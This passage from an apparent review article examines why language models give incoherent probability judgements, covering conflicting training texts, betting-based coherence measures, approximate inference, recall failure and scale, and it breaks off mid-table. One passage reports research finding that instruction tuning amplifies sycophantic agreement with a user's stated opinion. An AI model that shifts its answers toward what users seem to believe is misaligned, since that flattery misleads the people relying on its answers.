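The predictor is coherent within each style. In a formal context, for example, it gives 0.8 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, which sum to 1. But a trader can use formal language to sell it a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if Ana is taller, then use casual language to buy an identical ticket from it for 20 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 60 cents whether or not Ana is taller.

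That is a profit of 0.6 on a pair of one-unit bets, or 0.3 per unit staked, the measure Andrews and Sarkar use. Dragonevskiy states the theorem with the larger figure, ρ, but the paper's definition limits the total stake to one unit, which gives ρ/2. The smaller figure also matches the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which are 0.5 in both styles.

Training favours the incoherent credences because they predict the texts better. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. The average penalty is 0.50 with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 0.69 with 0.5 in both styles. No part of the penalty compares the model's formal answer with its casual one, so a difference between them adds no penalty. The theorem describes an ideal predictor, so it does not depend on limits on computation.

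### Whether style is evidence

It seems rational for the model to take style into account, since a formal style is evidence that the first author is writing. "This formal text will say that Ana is taller" and "this casual text will say that Ana is taller" are different events, so the model can coherently give them different probabilities.

Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that users choose the language and format of their questions freely, so whether they ask formally or casually is not evidence about Ana's height. Users want to know about Ana, but the model's probabilities are predictions about an author. These probabilities are incoherent only when people treat them as credences about Ana, which is how they use a chatbot's answers.

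This reply is convincing for the style of a question, but if careful writers tend to be formal, the style of a source is some evidence of whether its claims are true. A good model would use that evidence when it reads the source and ignore the style of later questions about it. Dragonevskiy's requirement therefore covers only contexts that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent.

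### Knowledge that stays with one kind of text

A fact that nobody disputes can also become tied to one kind of text. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, trained a model with 162 million parameters on roughly equal amounts of Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. In place of facts, they used random strings of 8 to 512 special tokens, which a model can complete only if it has memorised them. They inserted 32 strings into the Wikipedia text and 32 others into the stories, each 8,192 times. To test the model, they placed the beginning of a string at the end of a new passage of either kind and measured the probability the model assigned to the rest.

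After 16 passes through the data, the model completed the strings almost perfectly in the kind of text where it had learned them. When the strings appeared in the other kind of text, the typical probability of each correct token was 0.995 for Wikipedia strings and 0.985 for story strings. Because these probabilities multiply across tokens, the model would correctly complete a 100-token string with a probability of about 62 per cent for Wikipedia strings and 22 per cent for story strings.

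Two changes to the training data nearly closed the gap:

- Zhou and Zhang inserted half of the strings into both kinds of text, equally often. The model then also recalled the other half much better in the unfamiliar kind of text, with a probability of 97 to 99 per cent per 100 tokens. They consider this impractical for real facts, because somebody would have to rewrite a large share of the training text.
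- They also trained a model on windows of text as short as eight tokens, so that a string often appeared with little of the surrounding passage. This raised the probability above 99.9 per cent, which suggests that the model had been relying on the passage to recall the string.

Good prediction did not require this failure, as it did with the two authors. The story strings never appeared in Wikipedia text, so a model that recalled them equally well everywhere would have predicted the training text just as well. Training merely did nothing to encourage such recall, much as training on "A is B" does little to teach a model to infer "B is A".

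Zhou and Zhang also looked for the effect in GPT-4o, using three Wikipedia passages, each missing a fact. GPT-4o rewrote each passage as a bedtime story, then filled the gap 100 times in each version. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent, as graded by GPT-4o itself.

| Missing fact | Wikipedia passage | Bedtime story |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace and education of the composer Masayoshi Soken | 48.0 | 25.9 |
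| First four albums of the singer Khalil Fong | 93.3 | 62.0 |
| Job of the writer Ted Chiang's father | 78.3 | 28.5 |

Three hand-picked passages are weak evidence, and the stories differed in more than style. The one about Soken describes his love of music just before the gap, and in one attempt GPT-4o gave him a degree in music composition instead of chemistry.

### Whether scale removes the conflict

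Dragonevskiy writes that no amount of data or scale removes the incoherence. For a model trained only to predict text, this follows from the theorem, because a better predictor gets closer to credences of 0.8 and 0.2. Larger models could avoid it only if they did not just match their texts, for example because true statements fit together and are easier to learn than false ones.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction favours the truth in this way. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, then calculated:

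share of the truth = p(right solution) / [p(right solution) + total p of the possible wrong solutions]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50 per cent. Models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters scored 49.3 to 50.7 per cent when the wrong solutions followed one false rule for each type of problem, and 54.5 to 56.8 per cent when the errors were random. Learning to predict text therefore led the models to favour correct solutions slightly over random errors but not over consistent ones, and larger models did no better. In one exception, a smaller model scored 55.6 per cent against a false rule of a different design. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied text.

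Training on conflicting texts can favour the true claim when that claim helps predict other training texts. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The training data also included examples of how some of the chatbots behaved, and these matched one source more often than the other. When asked about chatbots without examples, the fine-tuned model gave the more reliable source's answer. It had learned from the examples which source was more reliable, but the texts about Ana and Ben contain no such evidence. An ideal predictor would still repeat the less reliable source's claims when continuing an article from that source, so its output would still depend partly on context.

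### What instructions and rewards change

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, teaches it to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a chatbot answers as the Assistant whether a user writes formally or casually, and its answers to the two styles could stop differing.

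Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a little training can lead a model to imitate truthful authors in general. They fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human graders. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not produce a similar gain. Some of the improvement may come from learning that "no" is often the right answer to these questions. In small models trained on invented arithmetic, truthfulness carried over to new operations only if the training text contained a recognisable group of authors who were truthful across operations.

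Training with rewards has a more predictable effect, at least in theory. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model's probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best result of such training, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it with the strength of the penalty, β, written out:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

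Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Ana is taller, and the reward for saying so multiplies the odds of the right answer by 16. In the formal context, the odds rise from 4:1 to 64:1, a credence of 0.985. In the casual context, they rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a credence of 0.8. The gap between the two contexts shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.18. It would shrink by the same amount if raters wrongly rewarded "Ben", so a narrower gap does not mean the model is more accurate. For claims that nobody rates, the gap stays at 0.6 unless the model generalises from rated claims.

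Experiments also suggest that further training weakens the influence of context without removing it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put an extra sentence before factual questions, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Such true sentences lowered the accuracy of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 79 to 45 per cent, but that of the instruction-tuned version only from 79 to 73 per cent. False sentences about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered accuracy to 22 per cent in the pre-trained model and 55 per cent in the instruction-tuned one. Across three model families, instruction tuning reduced the average drop in accuracy by 40 to 70 per cent. It made opinions more stable in two families and less stable in the third.

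*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that, in most cases, pre-trained models follow a contradictory context at least as often as tuned ones, although the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the pre-trained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning barely changed the components that retrieve an answer but amplified those that carry an opinion the user has stated. A chatbot's answers may therefore depend less on the style of a question and more on what the user seems to believe.

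Dragonevskiy measured the remaining gap in small instruction-tuned models by asking the same questions in Russian, with "yes" or "no" as answers, and in English, with "true" or "false". Betting across the two formats earned an average of 0.151 per unit staked against Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.021 against the 3B version and 0.064 against the 7B version. The average differences in credence were 0.30, 0.04 and 0.13. The theorem predicts this kind of incoherence, but Dragonevskiy notes that the match does not test the theorem. The models may have been worse at Russian, or the two answer formats may have biased them differently.

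Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy on new facts from 55 to 83 per cent but did not reduce the average profit, which went from 0.097 to 0.116, a change within the variation between training runs. The profit fell to 0.041 only when training included an added objective that compares the model's answers across contexts.

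## Whether approximate inference explains the incoherence

Conflicting training texts can make even a perfect predictor contradict itself, but language models are also incoherent on questions where no texts disagree. GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent forecasts even though its prompt contained the same 60 stock returns in every session. One possible explanation is that a model has one coherent picture of the world but can do too little computation per question to give coherent answers. It would then answer from the few facts closest to each question, and its answers would conflict because different questions draw on different facts.

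### Exact and approximate inference

Inference here means calculating how probable a statement is from a model of how it and other statements depend on each other. Exact inference adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false statements in which that statement is true. A hundred statements have about 10³⁰ combinations, so exact inference is usually impractical unless the statements depend on each other in a simple way. Approximate inference uses a faster calculation, such as estimating the probability from a random sample of combinations.

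Belief propagation, another common approximation, passes summaries between facts that directly affect each other. It is exact if the links between facts form no closed loop, but can be wrong if they do. Suppose magnets link three coins, A, B and C, so that each pair tends to land on different sides. Each link on its own would make "different" nine times as probable as "the same". Since a coin has two sides, at most two of the three pairs can differ. Exact inference gives a weight of 9 × 9, or 81, to each of the six outcomes in which two pairs differ, and a weight of 1 to each of the two outcomes in which all the coins match. A and B differ in four of those six outcomes, so the probability that they differ is (4 × 81)/(6 × 81 + 2), or 0.66.

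Belief propagation can settle on 0.9 for every pair, as if the other two links did not exist. These credences add to 2.7, the same impossible total as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) proves that this can happen with three linked variables, but notes that it need not be a serious problem. The description of the coins is coherent, and the contradiction comes only from the approximate calculation. The hypothesis is that something similar happens in language models.

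### Credences that pass every local check

The contradiction is easiest to see if each pair of coins is certain to differ. Each coin then lands heads with probability 0.5, and each pair is equally likely to land heads–tails or tails–heads. Each pair's probabilities are possible on their own, and both pairs that include a given coin give it the same probability of heads. But B and C must both differ from A, so they match each other, and no outcome satisfies all three conditions. A trader can sell the believer a ticket on each pair for $1 that pays $1 if the two coins differ. The trader collects $3 and pays out at most $2.

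Mathematicians describe such cases with two sets of credences. In the notation of Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky, in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*, μₛ(j) is the probability that variable s has the value j, and μₛₜ(j,k) is the probability that s has the value j and t has the value k. The marginal polytope contains every list of such numbers that some single distribution p over all the variables could produce:

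MARG = { μ : μₛ(j) = p(xₛ = j) and μₛₜ(j,k) = p(xₛ = j, xₜ = k), for one distribution p }

The local relaxation of this set drops the requirement of a single distribution. It asks only that the probabilities for each variable add up to 1 and that each pair agrees with its two members:

LOCAL = { μ ≥ 0 : Σⱼ μₛ(j) = 1 and Σₖ μₛₜ(j,k) = μₛ(j) }

A polytope is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. MARG corresponds to global coherence and LOCAL to local consistency. Wainwright and colleagues show that the two sets are identical if the links between variables form no loop. If there is a loop, LOCAL also contains impossible credences like those about the coins.

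Optimising over LOCAL takes far less computation than optimising over MARG. For n variables with m values each, the number of conditions that define LOCAL grows no faster than m²n². The number of conditions that define MARG grows rapidly when there are loops, and *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (2012) describes MARG as intractable to optimise over for most models of this kind.

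### Traders with small portfolios

Dragonevskiy restates this difference in terms of bets. Checking whether an arbitrary set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking all groups of up to k statements is feasible for a fixed k. For example, a hundred statements contain 161,700 triples, each with at most eight combinations of true and false.

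A trader who can combine bets on at most k logically related statements can therefore exploit only the incoherence within such groups:

profit at level k = max over groups S of at most k statements [ distance from the credences in S to the nearest coherent credences in S ]

In the coin example, a trader limited to two statements earns nothing, because any two pairs of coins can differ, but one who can combine three earns a third of a dollar per dollar staked. Raising this limit, k, never lowers the profit, and once k covers every statement, the trader can exploit any incoherence. Dragonevskiy says the underlying mathematics is old and claims as new only the correspondence between limited traders and levels of local consistency.

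Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computation can be coherent only up to some level. This does not quite follow, because coherence alone can take little computation. A program could pick one complete description of the world at random and give a credence of 1 to everything true in it. It would be coherent but mostly wrong. It is harder to be coherent while also taking account of what one knows.

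NP-completeness also cannot explain the incoherent stock forecasts. The 14 questions about each stock distinguished only four outcomes, so a coherent set of answers was easy to compute. GPT-OSS-120B gave coherent answers when it received all the questions together. If limited computation caused the incoherence, the limit must have applied to what the model computed in each separate session.

### Reasoners who are still thinking

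Researchers used these ideas to describe ideal reasoners with limited time before applying them to language models. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a coherent reasoner must be certain of every mathematical theorem. This includes every true statement about what a computer program will output, so no program can compute such credences. They are the credences someone would reach after thinking forever.

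Their alternative allows errors along the way but requires the reasoner to notice simple patterns in time. Suppose a quick method produces an endless series of triples of statements, and exactly one statement in each triple is provably true. As the reasoner works through the series, its credences in the three statements must approach a total of 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a related standard in terms of trading. The reasoner's credences serve as prices, and the reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits over time. Traders may still find a limited number of Dutch books.

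These standards show that a sensible reasoner can be temporarily incoherent, but they are little help in judging a language model at any one moment. They apply to a reasoner whose credences keep improving, while a language model's weights stay the same between conversations.

### Learning the world in small pieces

A more concrete reason for local answers is that training texts are themselves local. Wikipedia's page on France names its capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that written reasoning helps because it joins facts that seldom appear together. If B carries all of A's influence on C, a model can work out the link as follows:

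p(C given A) = Σ_B p(C given B) × p(B given A)

Suppose a model has learned that B has a probability of 0.9 if A is true, and that C has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if it is not. Reasoning through B then gives C a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, if A is true. But if A and C never appeared together in the training texts, the model may give an uninformed 0.5 when asked directly how probable C is if A is true. Its credences then contradict each other, even though each link it learned is accurate. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for simple chains like this, reasoning through the intermediate variables gives less biased answers than direct prediction.

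They also trained small language models on data from ten artificial worlds, each with 100 connected variables. Each training example listed the values of only some of the variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. When the examples covered neighbouring variables, the models estimated the relationships between these pairs much better if they first generated values for other variables. About 70 per cent of the time, the variables they generated fully connected the pair. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. When each example covered almost all the variables, intermediate steps did not help substantially.

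This supports part of the hypothesis, since the models had learned accurate local links and needed more computation to combine them. But they needed that computation only because of how they had learned. When two variables had often appeared together, the models gave almost perfect answers without intermediate steps.

### Answers based on a few samples

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, proposed a specific form of approximate inference. They borrowed it from the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. On this theory, a person has coherent underlying probabilities but estimates each one from a few mental samples, then moves the estimate towards 0.5 to allow for the small number. For an event with an underlying probability of θ, the average answer is

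average answer = N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the pull towards 0.5. Suppose N is 8 and β is 1, and an event with a probability of 0.6 consists of two parts with probabilities of 0.3 each. The average answers are 0.34 for each part and 0.58 for the whole, so the parts add up to 0.10 too much. With 98 samples, the excess would be 0.01. An event and its opposite should still add up to 1 on average, because the pull raises one as much as it lowers the other.

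Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, using 24 pairs of events such as rainy and cold weather in England. Larger models deviated less, as they would if they took more samples. The evidence is weak, however, because a program that always answered 0.5 would produce the same pattern of errors, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge.

Later results fit the theory less well. In the stock example, the two parts added up to less than the whole rather than more. The theory also predicts that credences in a statement and its negation will sum to 1 on average, but Qwen3.8-27B's averaged above or below 1 depending on how researchers measured them.

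### Whether linked questions are harder

If limited computation causes incoherence, models should do worse on questions that require them to combine more facts. The forecasts that linked two stocks or two days are weak evidence for this, because additional links also give a trader more to exploit.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, provides a better test. In one example, the prompt contains reports on whether a textile plant will close, along with how often each newspaper has been right before. One of the papers, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. The model states, in separate conversations, the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the Gazette is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each of those cases. Coherent answers obey the averaging rule described earlier for patients' age groups, known as the law of total probability:

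p(closes) = p(careful) × p(closes, given careful) + p(careless) × p(closes, given careless)

The correct calculation is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash compares a model's direct answer with the sum its other answers imply, using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A direct answer of 0.40 and an implied answer of 0.307 differ by 0.41 in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a log-odds difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

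The table gives the average difference for two kinds of problem. In the diagnosis problems, the model infers which of three faults a machine has. In the linked-claims problems, it judges whether several statements are all true, such as that a company occupies a certain building and publishes a certain author. All the names are invented. The prompt gives either exact probabilities or verbal descriptions such as "usually".

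| Model | Diagnosis, exact | Diagnosis, verbal | Linked claims, exact | Linked claims, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.230 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.234 | 0.368 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.169 | 0.641 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.002 | 0.275 | 0.109 | 0.438 |
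| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.376 | 0.798 |

Every model was less coherent on linked claims than on diagnosis problems with the same kind of description, as the hypothesis predicts. But the linked claims differ from the diagnosis problems in more than the number of steps, and the exact diagnosis column is based on only five problems.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent incoherence from variation in the answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average difference across all the problems, 0.26. GLM's difference came mostly from variation, and its persistent part, 0.11, could be due to chance. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Approximate inference could produce either pattern, because random samples vary between attempts and belief propagation can make the same error every time.

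### Whether more computation helps

Reasoning before answering makes a large difference. In the protein and animal-guessing tasks of Filbry and colleagues, models chose which experiments to run or questions to ask and updated their credences on the results. Without reasoning, all five models eventually gave the right answer a probability that averaged more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian experimenter's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter on the simpler protein task.

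Longer reasoning does not seem to improve coherence much, however. Of the models Potash tested, all of which could reason, the two most coherent were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question to the same model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. The models determined how long they reasoned, though, so this was not a direct test of additional computation. A better test would control the amount of reasoning and vary it directly.

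Another of Potash's results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If direct answers are approximations that save computation, combining a model's answers to the smaller questions should usually get closer to the truth than asking it directly, as it did in the experiments by Prystawski and colleagues. For Potash's seven models, the combined answer was closer on only 39 to 49 per cent of the problems. The models may already have worked through the smaller questions while reasoning towards their direct answers, but then the direct and combined answers should have agreed.

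### Contradictions that are cheap to avoid

Some contradictions have little to do with how much computation inference takes. Reversing a fact in the prompt takes almost no computation, so the reversal curse needs another explanation, such as that models store facts in only one direction. A model that stores facts this way may have to search through many candidates to answer the reversed question. The approximate inference hypothesis could describe that search, but it wouldn't explain why the model needs it.

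Handling rewordings and negations also takes little computation. Dragonevskiy tested small models on statements paired with their negations or paraphrases. Qwen2.5 7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and about who was older. But a trader's typical profit per unit staked was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for such pairs. Comparing the lengths of two rivers takes no more steps than comparing two ages. Dragonevskiy attributes the difference to facts the model does not know for sure.

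Sometimes a model seems to answer a different question from the one it received. In one of Potash's problems, technicians charged some batteries slowly and others quickly, and tended to choose slow charging for batteries from one production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to give the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, the exact share that kept their capacity among the batteries the technicians had charged slowly. The right answer, 0.605, followed from the probabilities it gave for each production line. DeepSeek used an average of 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer in this study, so lack of computation is an unlikely cause.

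### Failed recall in people

People also contradict themselves about simple facts, and experiments suggest that memory is often the reason. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, gave 500 people sets of three questions, such as:

- Do whales have hair?
- Are whales mammals?
- Do all mammals have hair?

In this order, 20.5 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers. When the order was reversed, so that people thought about mammals and hair before the question about whales, only 8 per cent did. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set of answers that included it as inconsistent.

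Afterwards, the participants saw all three of their answers together and could change them. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to make changes, and they usually changed an answer that was causing the conflict. This suggests that they wanted their beliefs to agree but had not noticed the contradiction.

Some participants might have understood a question differently after reading the others. To test this, Sommer and Lombrozo compared ordinary sets of questions with deliberately ambiguous ones. For example, many people agree that all ducks lay eggs until someone asks about male ducks. Among participants who gave inconsistent answers, 42 per cent blamed their answers in the ordinary sets, compared with 8 per cent in the ambiguous sets. Misunderstanding may still explain many of the inconsistencies in the ordinary sets, where 56 per cent blamed their reading of the question.

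Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people make their beliefs consistent only when they have the relevant ones in mind together. They regard inconsistency as normal, because nobody could check all their beliefs against each other. Their account resembles the approximate inference hypothesis, but it attributes the failure to recall rather than reasoning. People who remember that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair have no trouble concluding that whales have hair.

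The recall account fits several findings about language models. In one test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored almost all the facts but often failed to recall them without reasoning, and models contradict themselves more on obscure facts. The account also explains why seeing earlier answers in a conversation helps. But it cannot explain incoherence when all the evidence is in the prompt, as it was in the stock forecasts and in Potash's problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 still had an average difference of 0.376 on linked claims when every probability was stated.

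### One belief or none

Both the recall account and the approximate inference hypothesis assume that a model has something like a single underlying picture of the world. Perhaps it has none and answers each question separately.

The training method does not settle whether approximate inference explains the incoherence. Young, Chen and You (2023) show in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* that a model that predicts the next token always defines one coherent distribution over texts, even before training. If there are two possible tokens and each text is two tokens long, there are four possible texts, and three numbers fix their probabilities. A next-token model gives exactly three, one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first token. A masked model, which predicts either token from the other, gives four numbers, and these can conflict. The masked model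 UL2-20B gave different answers to two versions of the same question for 14 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions.

A chatbot's next-token probabilities are therefore always coherent as predictions of text, even when they conflict as credences about the world.

Smolin and Wilder found evidence for an intermediate position. Some weaker models gave incompatible answers to different forms of a question, but these could still reflect one underlying number expressed on different scales. For example, a model might state 0.6 whenever its bets imply 0.4. Its answers would conflict, but the cases would rank in the same order under both forms of question. If the order also changed, there would be less reason to attribute one belief to the model.

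A difference in scale cannot explain all of the persistent incoherence that Potash found. In every model except GLM, a simple tendency to give direct answers that were too high or too low accounted for at most a sixth of the incoherence, measured as a squared quantity. Most of the incoherence varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove it.

### How to separate the explanations

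The explanations are compatible, and each fits some contradictions better than others:

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate inference | Incoherence on linked claims when the evidence is in the prompt | Failures to reverse a fact or recognise a paraphrase | More computation for each question |
| Conflicting training texts | Answers that change with the style or format of a question | Incoherence about invented facts that appear only in the prompt | Training that compares answers across contexts |
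| Failed recall | Reversed and obscure facts | Incoherence when the evidence is in the prompt | Reminders of the relevant facts |
| No unified belief | Answers whose order changes with the form of the question | One number predicting most of a strong model's decisions | Possibly nothing short of different training |

For a direct comparison, researchers could train a model on facts about invented people and places, so that they know exactly what the training texts contain. They could then vary whether the relevant facts also appear in the prompt, how many of them a question requires, whether the training texts conflict, and how much the model may reason. Potash's problems cover facts in the prompt and the reversal experiments cover facts in the weights, but their results are hard to compare because the models and questions differed.

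If recall is the problem, putting the facts in the prompt should remove most of the incoherence, however many facts a question requires. If computation is the problem, the incoherence should remain even with the facts in the prompt, grow with the number of facts required, and shrink as the model reasons for longer. Contradictions that come from conflicting texts should appear only for the disputed facts and should vary with the style of the question, even if the model has plenty of time to reason. If the model has no unified belief, the order of its credences should change with the form of the same question, even when the texts it has read are consistent, the prompt contains all the facts, and the question requires only one of them.

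## Whether larger and more capable models are more coherent

Larger models and longer reasoning should reduce incoherence if it comes from too little computation, but a larger model trained only to predict text should remain incoherent if the cause is conflicting training texts. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't easily distinguish these explanations, because larger models also give more correct answers, and correct answers agree with each other however the model arrived at them.

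### Agreement that comes from accuracy alone

Suppose a model answers two equivalent yes-or-no questions independently and gets each right with probability 0.8. The answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If accuracy rises to 0.95, the probability of a match rises to 0.905, even though the answers are still independent.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, found a way to separate consistency from accuracy. They define consistency as the probability that a model gets two random wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of one problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

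consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

For a given overall accuracy A, consistency is lowest when θ equals A for every problem. It is then 1 − 2A(1 − A), the same as for independent answers. The average of θ(1 − θ) divided by A(1 − A) is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording. This share is 0 if the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong, and 1 if its answers are independent.

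Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 problems. Some problems give the beginning and end of a story, and the task is to choose which of two events more plausibly happened in between. In one, a man decides to buy a television and is happy with how it turned out. The table gives results for these story problems, in per cent. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

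| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency of independent answers | Variation due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.5 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 45 |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 64.9 | 58 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.4 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 42 |
| Word-counting program | 52.4 | 100 | 50.1 | 0 |

RoBERTa was 7 points more consistent than GPT-3 Curie, but its higher accuracy alone would have put it 20 points ahead if each model's answers had been independent of one another. Wording explains about the same share of the variation in both models. These models are several generations old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

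Accuracies of 20 and 80 per cent both produce 68 per cent agreement between independent answers, while an accuracy of 50 per cent produces only 50. A graph of agreement against accuracy is therefore U-shaped. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar U shape. Accuracy and consistency across paraphrases correlated at −0.51 among smaller models and +0.79 among larger ones. The paper interprets the positive correlation as evidence that larger models cope better with rewording, but accuracy alone could explain part of it.

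High accuracy can still produce a high consistency score after correcting for random guessing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compares models' answers with their own evaluations, rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On this scale, two independent yes-or-no answers, each correct 95% of the time, would agree 90.5% of the time and score (0.905 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.81.

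Larger models may also contradict themselves less because they commit to fewer answers. Mohammad and Hasan compared Llama 3 models with one billion and eight billion weights on their logic problems. The larger model had a lower contradiction score and was right more often when it committed to an answer, but it did so on far fewer problems. They attribute its lower contradiction score to these abstentions rather than to better reasoning.

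### One belief behind sixteen answers

The strongest evidence that capable models are more coherent comes from Smolin and Wilder, who ranked nine models by a general index of capability instead of by size. Their cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. With z as the single degree of belief that they assumed behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case, they fitted the following for each yes-or-no decision j:

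logit(probability of "yes") = aⱼ + bⱼ × logit(z)

where logit means the log-odds and bⱼ is positive. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ depend on the question but stay the same for every case, so only z can explain why a model treats two patients differently. Smolin and Wilder then tested the predictions on cases they had not used for fitting.

The size of b shows how closely a decision follows the belief. Suppose a model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when z is 0.2. If b is 4, it says "yes" 4 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.3. If b is 1, the figures are 31 and 63 per cent. The curves were shallow and noisy for weak models and closer to a sharp threshold for strong ones. For the most capable models, the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions for any model,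 which suggests that the weak models' answers were noisy rather than based on two separate beliefs.

Effects of framing also faded with capability. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of illness is at least 20 per cent.
- Missing an illness is four times as costly as a false alarm.
- A bet gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise.

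Saying "yes" in all three versions whenever credence is above 0.2 gives the best average result. Weaker models switched at different credences depending on the version, and often needed a higher credence to accept the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, showed almost no difference between versions. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two versions and two fields also predicted decisions in the third version and the third field, but it was much less accurate for weaker models.

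The accuracy problem applies here too. Each prompt contained all the evidence about the case, so a model that estimated the risk well every time would give matching answers even if it worked each one out from scratch. The results show that strong models reach similar conclusions from the same evidence in separate conversations, but not whether the beliefs stored in their weights are coherent.

The match between conversations also doesn't mean that a model has settled on a belief before it starts to reason, since about half of the variation in its stated probabilities came from the sampled reasoning. Answers also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder measured this only for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so it is unknown whether the GPT-5.6 models reach more similar conclusions each time they reason.

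### Larger models and Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found a clear relationship with size. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes reading social observers. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the researchers calculated how far the log-odds should move under Bayes' rule and how far they did move:

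expected shift = ln[p(x given c₁) / p(x given c₂)]

observed shift = ln[p(c₁ given x) / p(c₂ given x)] − ln[p(c₁) / p(c₂)]

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two shifts, calculated here across 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and earlier conversation. The researchers tested only pre-trained models and elicited the priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate contexts. The table gives the coefficient for a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, with sizes in billions of weights.

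| Family | Smaller model | Coefficient | Larger model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
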